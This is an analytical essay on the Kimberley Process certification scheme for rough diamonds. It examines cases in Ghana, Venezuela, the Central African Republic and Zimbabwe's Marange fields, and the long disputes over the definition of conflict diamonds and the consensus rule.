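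That same month, UN experts reported that rebel diamonds were leaving through Ghana. Ghana's government, unlike the rebels, had a certified export trade that it could lose. The Kimberley Process's *Final Communiqué* (2006) announced a plan to help Ghana strengthen its controls, warned that Ghana could otherwise lose its status, and arranged for a review mission to return within three months.

Independent experts then examined every shipment before it left Ghana to confirm that the stones came from there. Ghana also began to license miners and produce better estimates of its output. In October 2007 the UN's experts praised its "remarkable efforts", and a month later the participants agreed to base future monitoring on risk. They ended the supervision in 2011.

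The threat of suspension changed Ghana's conduct without cutting off its honest exporters. But smugglers had other routes, and in 2013 the KP Civil Society Coalition still complained about poor controls in Ivory Coast's neighbours and in the trading centres. The war had ended by then, and Ivory Coast was building the controls it needed to return. The Security Council has since lifted its embargo.

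### Venezuela

Venezuela avoided expulsion by withdrawing from the trade. A civil society report documented serious violations there in 2006, and by that October the government had not invited a review visit. It accepted one at the Brussels meeting in November 2007, but only after what the chair, Karel Kovanda, called "delicate negotiations". A year later Venezuela announced that it would "separate" from the scheme for two years. It would remain a participant but would not import or export rough diamonds until it had credible controls.

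Venezuela had formally imposed the full penalty on itself, but mining continued. It reported zero exports, while most of its diamonds were probably smuggled into Guyana and Brazil, where dealers could pass them off as local. The ban was meant to last two years but lasted much longer. The Kimberley Process (2013) had to clarify on its website that Venezuela could not trade in rough diamonds, and insisted that the country host a review mission before it could participate fully again. There was no consensus for expelling Venezuela, though expulsion would have added little to a ban that already covered all its lawful trade. Venezuela eventually returned to certified trade.

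Brazil, by contrast, voluntarily stopped exporting diamonds for six months in 2006 to clean up its trade, after a civil society investigation had exposed fraud. The authorities opened a criminal investigation and tightened their controls, and exports resumed. Brazil's government acted as though it wanted the lawful trade back. The other participants had little left to threaten Venezuela with, because its government could apparently do without that trade.

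### The Central African Republic

The conflict in the Central African Republic was closer to the kind of war that had led to the scheme. Rebels took control of diamond areas in the east in 2010, and in March 2013 a rebel movement overthrew the government. The participants suspended the country in May.

Unlike Congo-Brazzaville, the Central African Republic had its own diamonds and many people who lived off them. JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic* cites an estimate that 150,000 to 300,000 people dig for diamonds and gold there by hand. The suspension left all the diamond diggers among them without a lawful export market, whether or not they worked near rebels.

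Many people in the Central African Republic could still sell diamonds to smugglers. The country borders Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which both participate in the Kimberley Process and whose dealers can obtain certificates. Smuggling to and from Sudan, which was not a participant, had also been a concern since 2010. Official statistics can't show how many diamonds crossed these borders, because smuggled stones that receive certificates are recorded as the neighbours' own.

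A suspension that smugglers can evade may still reduce rebels' income, because smugglers pay less for the diamonds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's diggers find diamonds worth $10 million a year, half of them on land that rebels control. The rebels take 30 per cent of the value of that half, or $1.5 million. Without a suspension, dealers export all the stones through official channels, and the government collects a 10 per cent tax, or $1 million. After the suspension, smugglers buy all the stones and pay 20 per cent less. The rebels' income falls to $1.2 million, but the government loses all its tax revenue. If control of the smuggling routes then lets the rebels raise their share to 40 per cent, they earn $1.6 million, which is more than before the suspension.

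The 2006 review partly supports the hopeful version. It claimed that illicit diamonds had become cheaper relative to certified ones, though it gave no prices. Hans Merket of the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research group, thought the Central African ban had mostly done harm. He told JCK that it had "largely fueled smuggling and illegal activity" and let the participants disclaim responsibility for the country's corruption and criminal networks. He gave no figures either, and smuggling would probably have grown during the war even without the ban.

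The participants allowed certain regions to export again in 2016 and eased the ban further in 2018. In the invented example, if the government-controlled half of the diamond fields could export, the government would recover $500,000 in tax and the diggers there would again get the full price. But a dealer could then earn the 20 per cent price difference by carrying a stone from a banned field to an approved one. Officials would struggle to detect this where people dig in river gravel.

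The participants lifted the rest of the ban on 15 November 2024, at their annual meeting in Dubai. A review mission had found that the country met the scheme's minimum requirements. A month earlier, however, the International Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, had reported that rebels were still fighting the government in many rural areas, particularly around gold and diamond mines.

Both findings can be true, since a government may have working controls at its export office and in the areas it holds while rebels profit from mines elsewhere. But the decision meant the scheme no longer designated any country's stones as conflict diamonds, so importing authorities now have less reason to examine Central African parcels closely.

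The chair, Ahmed bin Sulayem, had an interest in the outcome because he also heads the Dubai free zone DMCC, and Dubai's traders stood to gain another lawful supplier. He travelled to the Central African Republic and pressed for a review mission to speed up its return, according to the Kimberley Process (2024). But support for lifting the ban went well beyond Dubai. Britain welcomed the decision in the FCDO's *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024), though it urged the country's government to comply fully with its obligations. Feriel Zerouki, then president of the World Diamond Council, said that artisanal miners needed legitimate routes to market. The civil society coalition, usually the scheme's harshest critic, also called the decision right.

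The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition supported lifting the ban because it thought the ban had failed. In November 2025 it told participants that embargoes "without strong accompanying measures" were counterproductive because they fuelled smuggling and violence instead of stopping them. The coalition did not specify the measures in that statement, but Liberia's return to lawful trade gives some idea of what they might be.

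Liberia was under a UN diamond ban until April 2007. An expert mission found that the ban and action by the Liberian government had cut visible artisanal mining operations from 16 to three during 2004, although UN experts still estimated production at about $1.2 million a month in 2005. Several governments, UN agencies and the World Diamond Council then helped train and equip the officials who would certify Liberia's diamonds. The Security Council lifted the ban after a third expert mission approved the new controls, and official exports began in September 2007. Liberia had advantages that the Central African Republic lacked, including a lasting peace and a large UN mission. But its diggers could sell legally again at about the time the government became able to supervise the trade, whereas many Central African diggers waited 11 years to do so, and some of the mines were still in a war zone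 when legal sales resumed.

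## Zimbabwe's Marange fields

In Zimbabwe the government's own soldiers profited from the diamonds, whereas rebels profited from Central African diamonds. The participants argued for two years about what the scheme could do about the soldiers' profits.

### The diamond rush and the killings

In June 2006 villagers found diamonds at Marange, a dry, poor district near Zimbabwe's border with Mozambique. A British-registered company held the exploration rights, but the government of President Robert Mugabe cancelled them, and officials of his party, ZANU-PF, declared the fields open to anyone. According to Human Rights Watch's *Diamonds in the Rough* (2009), the state's diamond marketing company then bought stones from unlicensed diggers, which Zimbabwean law forbade. It paid much less than foreign smugglers did, so most of the diamonds left through Mozambique, South Africa and Harare airport.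 At the peak of the rush, in October 2008, more than 35,000 people were digging or buying at Marange.

In November 2006 the police had moved in to stop illegal mining, but many officers took bribes or ran their own digging gangs. On 27 October 2008 the government sent in the army. More than 800 soldiers arrived by truck, while helicopters fired live rounds and tear gas into the fields and surrounding villages. The operation lasted three weeks, and Human Rights Watch concluded that soldiers killed at least 214 miners.

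That figure rests on interviews with more than 100 people, some of whom had counted the dead. Staff at the hospital in Mutare, the nearest city, received 107 bodies from Marange in twelve days, many with bullet wounds. Another hospital received 17. Witnesses also described the burial of 72 bodies in one mass grave and 22 in another. These counts total 218 if they don't overlap. According to The Zimbabwean's *Army brutalises Marange villagers*, Zimbabwe's deputy mines minister told a Kimberley Process meeting in June 2009 that there had been no killings, which the hospital counts make very hard to believe.

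The army stayed after the operation. Inflation had made soldiers' pay almost worthless, and an officer told Human Rights Watch that military leaders wanted to reward discontented troops with a share of the diamonds. Units took turns at Marange, where soldiers forced villagers, including children, to dig for them.

### A recommendation to suspend

Bernhard Esau, the Namibian deputy minister who chaired the Kimberley Process in 2009, visited Zimbabwe that March. He asked its government to end the violence but doubted that suspending Zimbabwe would help, because smugglers would still get Marange's diamonds to market. The later ban on Central African diamonds showed that this worry was reasonable. Human Rights Watch replied that the participants had been talking to Zimbabwe since 2006 while the abuses got worse, and that without a penalty the government had little reason to change.

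A review mission visited from 30 June to 4 July. Its members saw soldiers supervising illegal miners as they washed gravel, and heard first-hand accounts of killings, according to *Final KP Review Mission Report Calls Zimbabwe to Suspend Self from KP* (Golan, 2009). The mission also found that Zimbabwe's trade figures differed from those of the European Community and the United Arab Emirates by 205,845 carats in 2007 and 470,084 carats in 2008, equal to 30 and 59 per cent of national production.

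The mission judged that the smuggling should count as the state's own because parts of Zimbabwe's government were themselves moving diamonds out of Marange. Most governments under review could blame a gap like this on criminals, but the mission rejected that excuse for Zimbabwe. It recommended that Zimbabwe admit its non-compliance and halt its diamond trade, as Venezuela had done the year before. It also asked the Participation Committee to consider other measures, including a suspension of at least six months.

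### The work plan of November 2009

At their November 2009 meeting in Swakopmund, Namibia, the participants accepted the mission's finding of "credible indications of significant non-compliance" but did not suspend Zimbabwe. Other members of the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc, had opposed sanctions, according to Partnership Africa Canada's *Other Facets* (2010). Because decisions required consensus, their opposition was enough to prevent suspension. After a seven-hour session, described in JCK's *Kimberley Process Decision on Zimbabwe Stirs Controversy*, Zimbabwe agreed to a Joint Work Plan instead.

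The plan, annexed to the Kimberley Process's *Administrative Decision*, barred exports from Marange unless a monitor had examined and certified the shipment. The monitor was to have unhindered access and visit the relevant sites at least once a month. Zimbabwe also promised to license small-scale miners, tighten control of its border with Mozambique and have an independent auditor reconcile production and sales since 2007.

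This was narrower than suspension and in one respect better, because a suspension would also have stopped exports from Zimbabwe's two other diamond mines, Murowa and River Ranch. Neither mine had anything to do with the killings. According to the International Crisis Group, both were privately run and complied fully with the scheme.

But the plan was weak on the mission's most serious findings. Nearly every task had a deadline except the army's withdrawal, which was to happen in phases "as investors take occupation" of the fields. The government chose the investors, so it could decide how long the soldiers stayed. As Global Witness complained, the plan did not mention the abuses or the army's central role in mining and smuggling.

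### The monitor and the arrest of Farai Maguwu

The monitor needed Zimbabwe's approval, and the government rejected a European candidate. In February 2010 it accepted Abbey Chikane, the South African who had led the mission to Congo-Brazzaville in 2004. Chaim Even-Zohar, a diamond industry journalist, dismissed the appointment as "meaningless window dressing". He argued that Chikane could only check whether officials had followed export procedures, and that even if he saw soldiers kill someone at the mine, he could not refuse a certificate for that reason. Days later, according to Partnership Africa Canada, Mugabe said Zimbabwe could sell its diamonds "elsewhere" if it chose.

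After his first visit in March, Chikane reported that two companies had taken over a small section of Marange from the army but did not yet meet the scheme's standards. The companies, Mbada and Canadile, were joint ventures between a state mining corporation and South African firms with no known record in diamond mining. Retired senior officers held shares in both, according to Human Rights Watch's *Deliberate Chaos* (2010). Mbada had moved about 300,000 carats to Harare airport without telling the agencies responsible for diamond sales and security. Its chairman had already advertised an auction in the newspapers when the mines ministry stopped it.

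On 25 May Chikane met Farai Maguwu, who ran a small research centre in Mutare and belonged to the scheme's civil society coalition. Maguwu told him about continuing abuses, smuggling and the military presence. Two days later police and intelligence agents raided the centre, and police then beat and detained some of Maguwu's relatives. He turned himself in on 3 June. Prosecutors charged him with communicating false information prejudicial to the state, and he spent more than five weeks in detention before his release on bail on 12 July. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October, according to Amnesty International's *Zimbabwe court drops charges against diamond fields activist* (2010).

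Chikane wrote in his report that state intelligence officers had been present when he met Maguwu. He also told journalists that an intelligence official had opened his bag and copied private emails from participating governments. Whether or not he was careless, anyone else at Marange who might have spoken to the monitor now had good reason to stay silent.

In early June Chikane concluded that Zimbabwe had met the scheme's minimum requirements. He relied on information from the government and the companies and on what he had seen himself, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Zim meets diamond trade standards, says monitor* (2010). Zimbabwe's government had organised his visits, so this was weak evidence about the parts of Marange that it didn't want him to see. A community leader told Human Rights Watch that the army still controlled perhaps more than 95 per cent of the fields. Chikane thought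 that withdrawing the army slowly would avoid a repeat of the 2006 diamond rush.

### The argument over conflict diamonds

Zimbabwe and its supporters argued that the army's conduct was outside the scheme's remit. There were no rebels at Marange, so its stones did not meet the definition of conflict diamonds. They said a government that sold its own diamonds was exercising its sovereignty, and that other bodies should investigate any crimes its soldiers had committed. Several southern African governments also depended on diamonds and were reluctant to let importing countries inspect their human rights records. Mugabe's government called the criticism an extension of Western sanctions.

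Critics replied that human rights had been part of the scheme from the start. They pointed to UN resolutions on conflict diamonds and to the core document's preamble, which mentions "systematic and gross human rights violations" in the wars that diamonds had financed. Human Rights Watch argued that the abuses at Marange were as serious as those committed by rebels, and that participants should therefore classify the stones as conflict diamonds.

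Zimbabwe had the stronger argument about the definition. The preamble refers to violations committed in conflicts fuelled by conflict diamonds, so it relies on the definition without widening it. Human Rights Watch implicitly conceded this when it also asked the participants to change the rules.

But the critics could have justified a suspension without the definition, because the review mission had found that Zimbabwe did not control its own mines and exports. A similar failure had been enough to expel Congo-Brazzaville. If soldiers could smuggle diamonds out of Marange, Zimbabwe's government could not reliably keep foreign stones out of its exports either. The critics' focus on human rights was understandable after so many deaths, but it helped Zimbabwe's supporters treat the dispute as one about the scheme's purpose rather than about unaccounted-for diamonds.

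The diamond industry was divided. In April 2009 the World Federation of Diamond Bourses, which represents diamond exchanges, asked its members not to trade in Marange stones. In January 2010 Martin Rapaport, who publishes the trade's most widely used price list, called for a complete halt. The Responsible Jewellery Council refused to join a ban but advised its members to be extremely cautious when buying rough diamonds on the open market. Both a boycott over Marange and a large supply of diamonds sold outside the scheme would hurt the whole trade.

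### From Tel Aviv to Kinshasa

The consensus rule had saved Zimbabwe from suspension. Once the work plan had stopped Marange's exports, the same rule let Zimbabwe's critics block their resumption by withholding agreement. Three days of talks in Tel Aviv in June 2010 ended without a decision. JCK reported that the United States, Canada and Australia opposed exports and, together with human rights groups, disputed Chikane's report.

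Zimbabwe had a fair procedural complaint. The November 2009 decision required the monitor to certify each shipment but did not say that participants also had to approve exports. However, it called on them to review progress at their 2010 meetings, and the critics could reasonably argue that Zimbabwe had not kept its other promises.

The two sides reached a compromise in St Petersburg on 15 July, three days after Maguwu's release on bail. By September, Zimbabwe could make two supervised exports of stones mined at two sites since 28 May. According to JCK's *Kimberley Process Strikes Deal With Zimbabwe*, Zimbabwe could sell its large stockpile only if two review missions approved. Golan (2010) attributed the deal to heavy pressure from the diamond industry on the minority of governments still holding out. The agreement came at the World Diamond Council's annual meeting, where those governments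 were surrounded by companies that wanted the dispute to end.

The supervised sales went ahead, but in November 2010 the participants negotiated for four days in Jerusalem and again failed to agree on what would happen next. Soon afterwards Partnership Africa Canada accused Chikane of approving all production from two of the mining concessions, including the stockpile, on his own authority. He confirmed that he was in Zimbabwe but would not say why, and officials told JCK that he was not on an approved mission (*Kimberley Process Zimbabwe Monitor Said to “Go Rogue”*).

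In March 2011 the scheme's new chair, Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of Congo, announced that exports from the approved Marange sites could resume. The United States, the European Union and Canada objected that a chair could not decide this without consensus. Yamba issued a similar decision at a meeting in Kinshasa that June, and civil society representatives walked out. Importing authorities that received parcels from Marange now had to choose between the chair's view and that of the governments that disagreed with him.

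That confusion probably made the critics more willing to compromise, because they could no longer count on other participants to refuse the stones. On 1 November 2011, again in Kinshasa, the participants agreed to allow exports from Marange mines that met the scheme's standards. Britain's Foreign Office minister, Bellingham (2011), called the agreement "robust but fair". NGOs had boycotted the meeting, and Global Witness objected that exports no longer depended in any meaningful way on the reforms promised in 2009. A year later the participants ended the special monitoring.

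### Controls, production and revenue

After 2009, far more of Zimbabwe's diamonds appeared in official statistics. The review mission's figures imply national production of about 800,000 carats in 2008. In 2012 Zimbabwe mined 10 per cent of the world's diamonds by weight, according to the KP Civil Society Coalition, which works out at more than 12 million carats.

Most of that increase must have come from industrial mining, because the smuggling recorded in 2008 was much too small to account for it. Even adding the whole gap of 470,084 carats to the production figure would have brought the total only to about 1.3 million. But industrial mining was part of the work plan, and a government can supervise a fenced mine with sealed sorting equipment more easily than thousands of people digging in open fields. So the plan probably improved controls at the company sites, though not necessarily elsewhere.

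In April 2010, during the plan's first months, a senior mines ministry official told Human Rights Watch that as much as 60 per cent of Marange's diamonds were still leaving illegally. That is close to the gap the mission had found for 2008, but the official was guessing. He added that the government accepted the companies' declared production figures without checking them. If companies under-reported their output, diamonds could keep disappearing without creating a discrepancy in Zimbabwe's statistics.

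Public revenue is a harder test, and Zimbabwe did badly on it. Tendai Biti, the finance minister, belonged to the Movement for Democratic Change, which had shared power with ZANU-PF since February 2009. He budgeted for $600 million in diamond revenue in 2012 and received less than a tenth of it. His target was unrealistic, because the coalition's figures show that Zimbabwe was not among the five largest producers by value that year, so its diamonds were worth less than about $1 billion, and the companies had costs to cover. Still, the state owned a large share of the mines, so the treasury should have received much more than it did.

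Some people in ZANU-PF and the army had a reason to keep the money from Biti. He had blocked new arms purchases, and diplomats believed the army was using Marange diamonds to buy weapons and other goods abroad, according to Partnership Africa Canada. Parliament could not find out where the money went either. Police and soldiers repeatedly turned its mining committee away from Marange, and company executives refused to answer the committee's questions.

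The largest estimate of the losses came from Mugabe, who claimed in 2016 that Marange's diamonds had earned more than $15 billion and the state had received less than $2 billion. The $15 billion figure is implausible because it would require almost $2 billion a year since the army's takeover, about twice the highest earnings for 2012 that are consistent with official figures. His government nevertheless used the losses to justify evicting the mining companies and handing the fields to a new state-owned company.

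The Kimberley Process had no rule about where the proceeds from diamond sales went, so ZANU-PF or the army could have kept them even with perfect compliance.

### Global Witness leaves

On 5 December 2011, a month after the Kinshasa agreement, Global Witness left the scheme, in which it had been an observer from the start. It argued that the participants had failed to stop the trade in Ivorian conflict diamonds, had tolerated years of violations by Venezuela and were now unwilling to prevent diamonds from financing violence in Zimbabwe. It feared that ZANU-PF would use the money to intimidate voters at the next election. Global Witness believed that the scheme's certificates were giving consumers false assurance, and that governments should instead require diamond companies to investigate their own suppliers.

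Other groups in the civil society coalition stayed and kept their access to review missions and confidential reports, which had been important in exposing what happened at Marange. But their presence also lent credibility to decisions they opposed. Global Witness had enough influence with journalists and governments to campaign from outside, whereas smaller African organisations had more to lose by giving up their access.

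### American and European sanctions

The United States and the European Union also had their own sanctions, which did not depend on the scheme's definition or anyone else's consent. In July 2008 the United States froze the assets of the state mining corporation and state diamond marketing company, and barred Americans from dealing with them. It added Mbada and another Marange company in December 2011. A diamond could now have a valid Kimberley certificate and still be illegal for an American to buy.

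The European Union had put the state mining corporation on its own sanctions list but removed it in September 2013. Belgium, whose traders wanted the diamonds, had pressed for the removal. Zimbabwe held an auction in Antwerp that December. The American measures lasted until March 2024, when the United States ended its Zimbabwe sanctions programme and replaced it with penalties on a shorter list of people and companies. That list included President Emmerson Mnangagwa but neither of the two state diamond companies.

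Zimbabwe was still under the American sanctions programme when it chaired the Kimberley Process in 2023 and hosted the annual meeting at Victoria Falls. Its critics could have used the consensus rule to block its selection but did not. American customs officers had been under orders since October 2019 to detain rough diamonds mined by hand at Marange, on suspicion that forced labour had produced them.

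## The definition of conflict diamonds and the consensus rule

The Kimberley Process' *Find answers to the big challenges we face* defines a conflict diamond as a rough diamond that "rebel movements or their allies" use to finance armed conflicts "aimed at undermining legitimate governments". Under this definition, forced labour at Marange did not make the diamonds mined there conflict diamonds, because the soldiers who profited from them worked for the government.

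The definition leaves out a lot of violence. A gang that extorts money from diggers is not a rebel movement unless it is also fighting the government. When a mining company's guards shoot trespassers, the diamonds are not financing an attempt to overthrow a government. An army that invades a neighbouring country may well be undermining a legitimate government, but it is not a rebel movement. A government's conduct can fall under the definition only if that government is an ally of rebels, as Liberia's arguably was when the RUF traded diamonds there for arms.

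Renuka's *How India seeks to strengthen global diamond governance* quotes a similar definition from the UN General Assembly in December 2000, which also requires the stones to come from areas held by forces opposed to a recognised government. Both definitions fit the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone well, but few later conflicts over diamonds have resembled those wars.

### One objection is enough

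The core document requires consensus but does not define it. Under the Kimberley Process's *Rules of Procedure of Meetings of the Plenary* (2003), which do define it, a decision passes if no participant at the meeting "expresses a formal objection". Any government at the meeting can therefore block a decision by objecting, but not by staying silent or staying away. The rules make no exception for a government whose own conduct is under discussion.

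Formally, a participant can veto its own suspension. The scheme has still removed countries, usually by avoiding a direct confrontation. In the early years the chair announced removals by notice, and participants said a country had been "dropped from the list", which Smillie (2010), in *Paddles for Kimberley*, called a euphemism. Later, participants relied on the consent of the government concerned. Venezuela announced it would suspend its own trade, though mining and smuggling continued, and Zimbabwe accepted a work plan.

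Any participant can also veto changes to the rules, including the rules of procedure. Between annual meetings, one participant can block another's request for a special session by opposing it within 14 working days.

An August 2001 working document from the negotiations, which Smillie quotes, proposed deciding procedural matters by simple majority. It also included an option to vote on everything else if participants could not reach consensus, with a larger majority required for some listed subjects. The negotiators could not agree on a voting procedure, so the final text provides only for consultations by the chair.

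Smillie, who co-wrote the 2000 study of Sierra Leone's diamonds, wanted to revive the voting option, with a simple majority deciding when consensus failed and a 75 per cent majority required for suspensions and changes to the list of participants. He argued that a veto favours whoever likes things as they are and rewards the least accommodating members. He also pointed out that a dictionary defines consensus as general agreement, not unanimity, but the 2003 rules had already settled what the word means in the Kimberley Process.

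### The attempts of 2012 and 2017–2019

In 2012 the scheme's US chair, the diplomat Gillian Milovanovic, proposed a much wider definition. According to Erika W. in *Redefining Conflict Diamonds*, it would have covered rough diamonds that finance, or are otherwise directly related to, "armed conflict or other situations of violence". The World Diamond Council supported discussing the proposal.

The Kimberley Process' *“Frequently Asked Questions” Concerning a Revised Definition of “Conflict Diamond”* argues for the change on the grounds that buyers would come to expect more from the word "conflict-free", and that fair rules would be easier to agree on before the next crisis than during it. It answers the objection that the Kimberley Process is not a human rights organisation by saying that conflict would remain the test, and that isolated incidents and violence unrelated to diamonds would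 not count. Restrictions could apply to particular mines, so a country would not have to lose its whole trade.

The 2012 proposal's examples of armed conflict included "a resort to armed force between States", so a war like Russia's invasion of Ukraine would have met the test if diamonds had helped to pay for it. The proposal also called for participants to agree on a procedure for deciding when the definition applied, because a definition is of little use if the accused government can veto the finding. The participants adopted neither the definition nor the procedure. In March 2025, Britain reminded the General Assembly that they had agreed in 2012 that the need for change was urgent (*UK statement on the Kimberley Process*, 2025).

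The next attempt began in 2017, when the participants created a committee on review and reform. Its four sub-committees covered subjects including the core document, peer review and a fund to help participants, according to the World Diamond Council's *Deconstructing the Kimberley Process*. At first, the observers from industry, civil society and the African Diamond Producers Association jointly backed a permanent secretariat and a conflict-of-interest policy, according to Mining Weekly's *World Diamond Council intersessional meeting guides industry*.

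IMPACT, formerly Partnership Africa Canada, left the Kimberley Process in December 2017, arguing that the certificates gave consumers false confidence and that governments' controls could not trace diamonds well enough to keep the supply chain clean. Global Witness had left six years earlier, so the scheme had lost the two organisations whose research had contributed most to its creation.

The review ended in New Delhi in November 2019 without a new definition, a permanent secretariat or the fund. *Conflict diamond certification scheme unable and unwilling to reform* (2019), from the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, quotes its coordinator, Shamiso Mtisi, as saying that participants "could only agree that, in fact, they do not agree on anything substantial". That was a little harsh, since the meeting also revised the rules for peer review and made the monitoring of Central African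 diamonds more flexible. Neither change exposed governments to new accusations, as a wider definition would have.

The participants also eventually agreed to set up a secretariat in Botswana, but agreeing to pay for it has been harder. In November 2025 the chair announced that the secretariat's long-term future was secure. Six months later it had a serious funding problem, and participants found "a path forward" at their meeting in Mumbai, according to GJEPC's *What We Saw this Week was the Kimberley Process at its Best*. At the end of 2026 the secretariat still had no agreed budget.

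### Dubai, November 2025

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed the argument over the definition. Until then, the usual example of state violence was an army or police force attacking diggers in its own country. Now Russia, a large producer, was at war with another Kimberley Process participant, and Western governments said diamond revenue was helping to pay for the war.

In May 2025 the African Diamond Producers Association proposed new wording for the definition, and statements at the end of that month's meeting in Dubai declared a breakthrough. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition saw no breakthrough and said in *Civil Society Questions the “Breakthrough”* that the divisions remained deep.

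The text that reached the annual meeting on 17 November would have extended the definition to cover violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private security companies "and other non-state actors". It would also have added armed conflict and "systematic or widespread violence" to the acts covered, and named mining communities among those the scheme protects. These details come from the World Diamond Council, as quoted in JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025). The phrase about systematic violence came from civil society, which had pushed for it for more than eight years.

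The chair, Ahmed bin Sulayem of the United Arab Emirates, said that 30 countries endorsed the change, including every African country at the meeting. The European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine rejected it because it left out violence by "state actors". Japan expressed no opinion. The United States did not attend, even online, and JCK could not establish whether the reason was the recent government shutdown or a loss of interest.

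The African association replied that its text was "carefully drafted" to avoid language that would affect participants' sovereignty. Feriel Zerouki, then president of the World Diamond Council, added that treaties never use the term "state actors" and that the scheme should follow the UN's language on non-state armed groups. The 2012 proposal had covered governments without mentioning them, by describing the violence instead of the people responsible for it. It had failed too, so wording was not the real obstacle.

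Both sides could appeal to sovereignty. Jaff Bamenjo, who then led the civil society coalition, told JCK that Ukraine was also defending its sovereignty when it asked how one participant could use diamond money to attack another. He called a definition limited to non-state groups a "lowering of standards". But the existing definition already excludes government forces, and the new one would have covered more non-state groups, so it would not have lowered the standard. His point is stronger if he meant that once participants had written the exclusion of government forces into a modern text, they would treat the question as closed for many years.

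The meeting could not choose a chair for 2026 either. Israel had blocked a bid by Qatar earlier in the year, and Zimbabwe volunteered but withdrew at the last minute. The Emirates offered to continue, but South Africa objected that the chair was supposed to rotate. The 2003 rules limit a chair to two consecutive years, and the Emirates had served in 2024 and 2025. South Africa suggested that the secretariat lead the scheme for a year, which some participants thought might break the rules.

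Cost, as well as politics, made it hard to find a chair. The chair has to host two international meetings a year, and many governments cannot or will not pay for them. The participants approved Ghana as vice-chair, to take over in 2027, and gave themselves another two weeks to find a chair for 2026. By late December, India had agreed to serve, according to the Hindustan Times' *India to take charge of UN-backed Kimberley Process on January 1* (2025). The participants also could not agree on a final communiqué, so each group published its own account.

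### Who blocked the reform

Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Fails to Expand Conflict-Diamond Definition* (2025) reported the industry's account that a "small number" of participants had blocked a reform that a "wide majority" supported. Zerouki had warned at the opening that anyone who vetoed the text would be turning their backs on diamond communities. Bin Sulayem accused "a handful of states" of bringing a geopolitical dispute into the scheme and asked why they would "deny Africa the victory".

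The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) replied in *Kimberley Process* (2025) that diamonds must never pay for conflicts of any kind. It also regretted that the Kimberley Process "was prevented from discussing" how Russian diamonds fund the war in Ukraine, but did not say who had prevented it. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition told the closing session that "vetoes came from all sides". Bamenjo was more specific, saying in IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025) that African countries, Russia and their allies did not want state forces included.

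Bin Sulayem was right that a few governments blocked the only text with a chance of passing, but the coalition's account is more complete. If the EU had put its own version to a decision, the African producers and Russia would have blocked it, and more governments would probably have objected to it than to the African version.

Some people doubted that the African text ever had a chance. Hans Merket of the International Peace Information Service told JCK that the EU would never accept a new definition in a scheme that certifies Russian diamonds as conflict-free. The EU's behaviour is consistent with this. Accepting the African text would have had few legal consequences for the EU, but it would have meant endorsing, during the war, an updated definition that still treated Russian diamonds as conflict-free.

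Even a definition that covered governments would not have led to Russia's suspension because, as the coalition pointed out, any decision that particular stones are conflict diamonds "would simply be vetoed" under the present system. Russia still had reason to resist a wider definition, which would have let importing governments argue that its certificates were false. The change would also have raised the same question about African governments' own police and soldiers.

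A few weeks before the meeting, IMPACT argued that the Kimberley Process was a poor model for governing other minerals, according to *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform* (2025). It noted that other sectors now make companies responsible for checking their suppliers. This avoids the veto, since a company can stop buying from a violent mine without anyone's consent. But in a joint statement published in IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer*, IMPACT, the coalition and others conceded that such checks alone cannot "guarantee security".

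### New Delhi, 2026

Zerouki expected the definition to wait until the next review cycle, which starts in 2028, but her successor, Ronnie VanderLinden, wanted to reopen it immediately. "We must pick up where we left off," he told the Mumbai meeting in May 2026, according to JCK's *WDC President*.

When the annual meeting opened in New Delhi on 30 November, he told participants that they needed "a decision on two words", IDEX Online reported. He presumably meant "state actors". The priorities that India's commerce secretary listed for his government included a sustainably funded secretariat and "clear, consensus-based procedures", but not a new definition, according to IANS. No public report of an agreement had appeared by 4 December, the last scheduled day, so the 2003 definition should be treated as still in force.

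### Would votes have kept everyone inside?

A vote in Dubai might have changed the outcome. Suppose bin Sulayem's 30 countries had voted for the African text, the six objectors had voted against it, and every other participant except the absent United States had attended but abstained. The result would depend on how the rules count the EU, which is one participant but has 27 member states. IDEX Online counted each member state and arrived at 32 dissenting voices.

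| Rule | EU has one vote | EU has 27 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Fails (6 objections) | Fails (32 objections) |
| Simple majority of votes cast | Passes, 30 to 6 | Fails, 30 to 32 |
| 75% of votes cast | Passes with 83% | Fails with 48% |
| 75% of all present | Fails with 51% | Fails with 35% |

So the "very small minority" that bin Sulayem complained about was also a narrow majority of the countries that took a side. Under the consensus rule, participants don't have to decide which count is right. The 2003 rules left a placeholder for a sentence on how organisations like the EU should take part in decisions, and participants would have to write that sentence before they could vote on anything important.

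If the EU had cast a single vote, a simple majority rule would have let the African producers adopt their definition over Europe's objections, but it would not have helped anyone suspend Russia. Under Smillie's 75 per cent rule, a suspension would need 45 votes if all 60 participants voted, and only six had been willing even to insist on the words "state actors". Russia would have been very unlikely to lose such a vote, so it would have had no need to leave the scheme.

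Zimbabwe was in a weaker position. Under Smillie's rule, 13 of the scheme's about 50 participants could have blocked a suspension in 2009. Southern African governments alone probably had fewer than 13 votes, and the review mission's findings might have persuaded many of the other participants to support suspension. If Zimbabwe had lost the vote, it would have gained little by walking out, because nearly all lawful buyers were inside the scheme. Mugabe's threat to sell elsewhere was serious only if other producers left too.

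Botswana would have been very unlikely to follow, since its economy depended on openly selling diamonds to the other participants. African producers would be more likely to leave if votes regularly went against them as a group. They mine most of the world's diamonds by weight, and with Russia, India and the Emirates they could run their own market. Giving each participant one vote would not account for this, because dozens of countries that only import diamonds could outvote the few that mine most of them.

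It is harder to say whether producers would have joined a scheme with majority voting. The failure to agree on a voting procedure before Interlaken suggests that some governments disliked majority voting, but Smillie does not say which ones, or whether any threatened to stay out. According to the core document's preamble, reproduced in the Kimberley Process's *Kimberly Process certification* (2017), the scheme should fully respect state sovereignty and adhere to consensus, so governments thought the veto was at least part of what they were accepting. Once the main trading centres had joined, the ban on trade with outsiders would have made it expensive for one producer to refuse over a voting rule, but several large producers refusing together could have stopped the launch.

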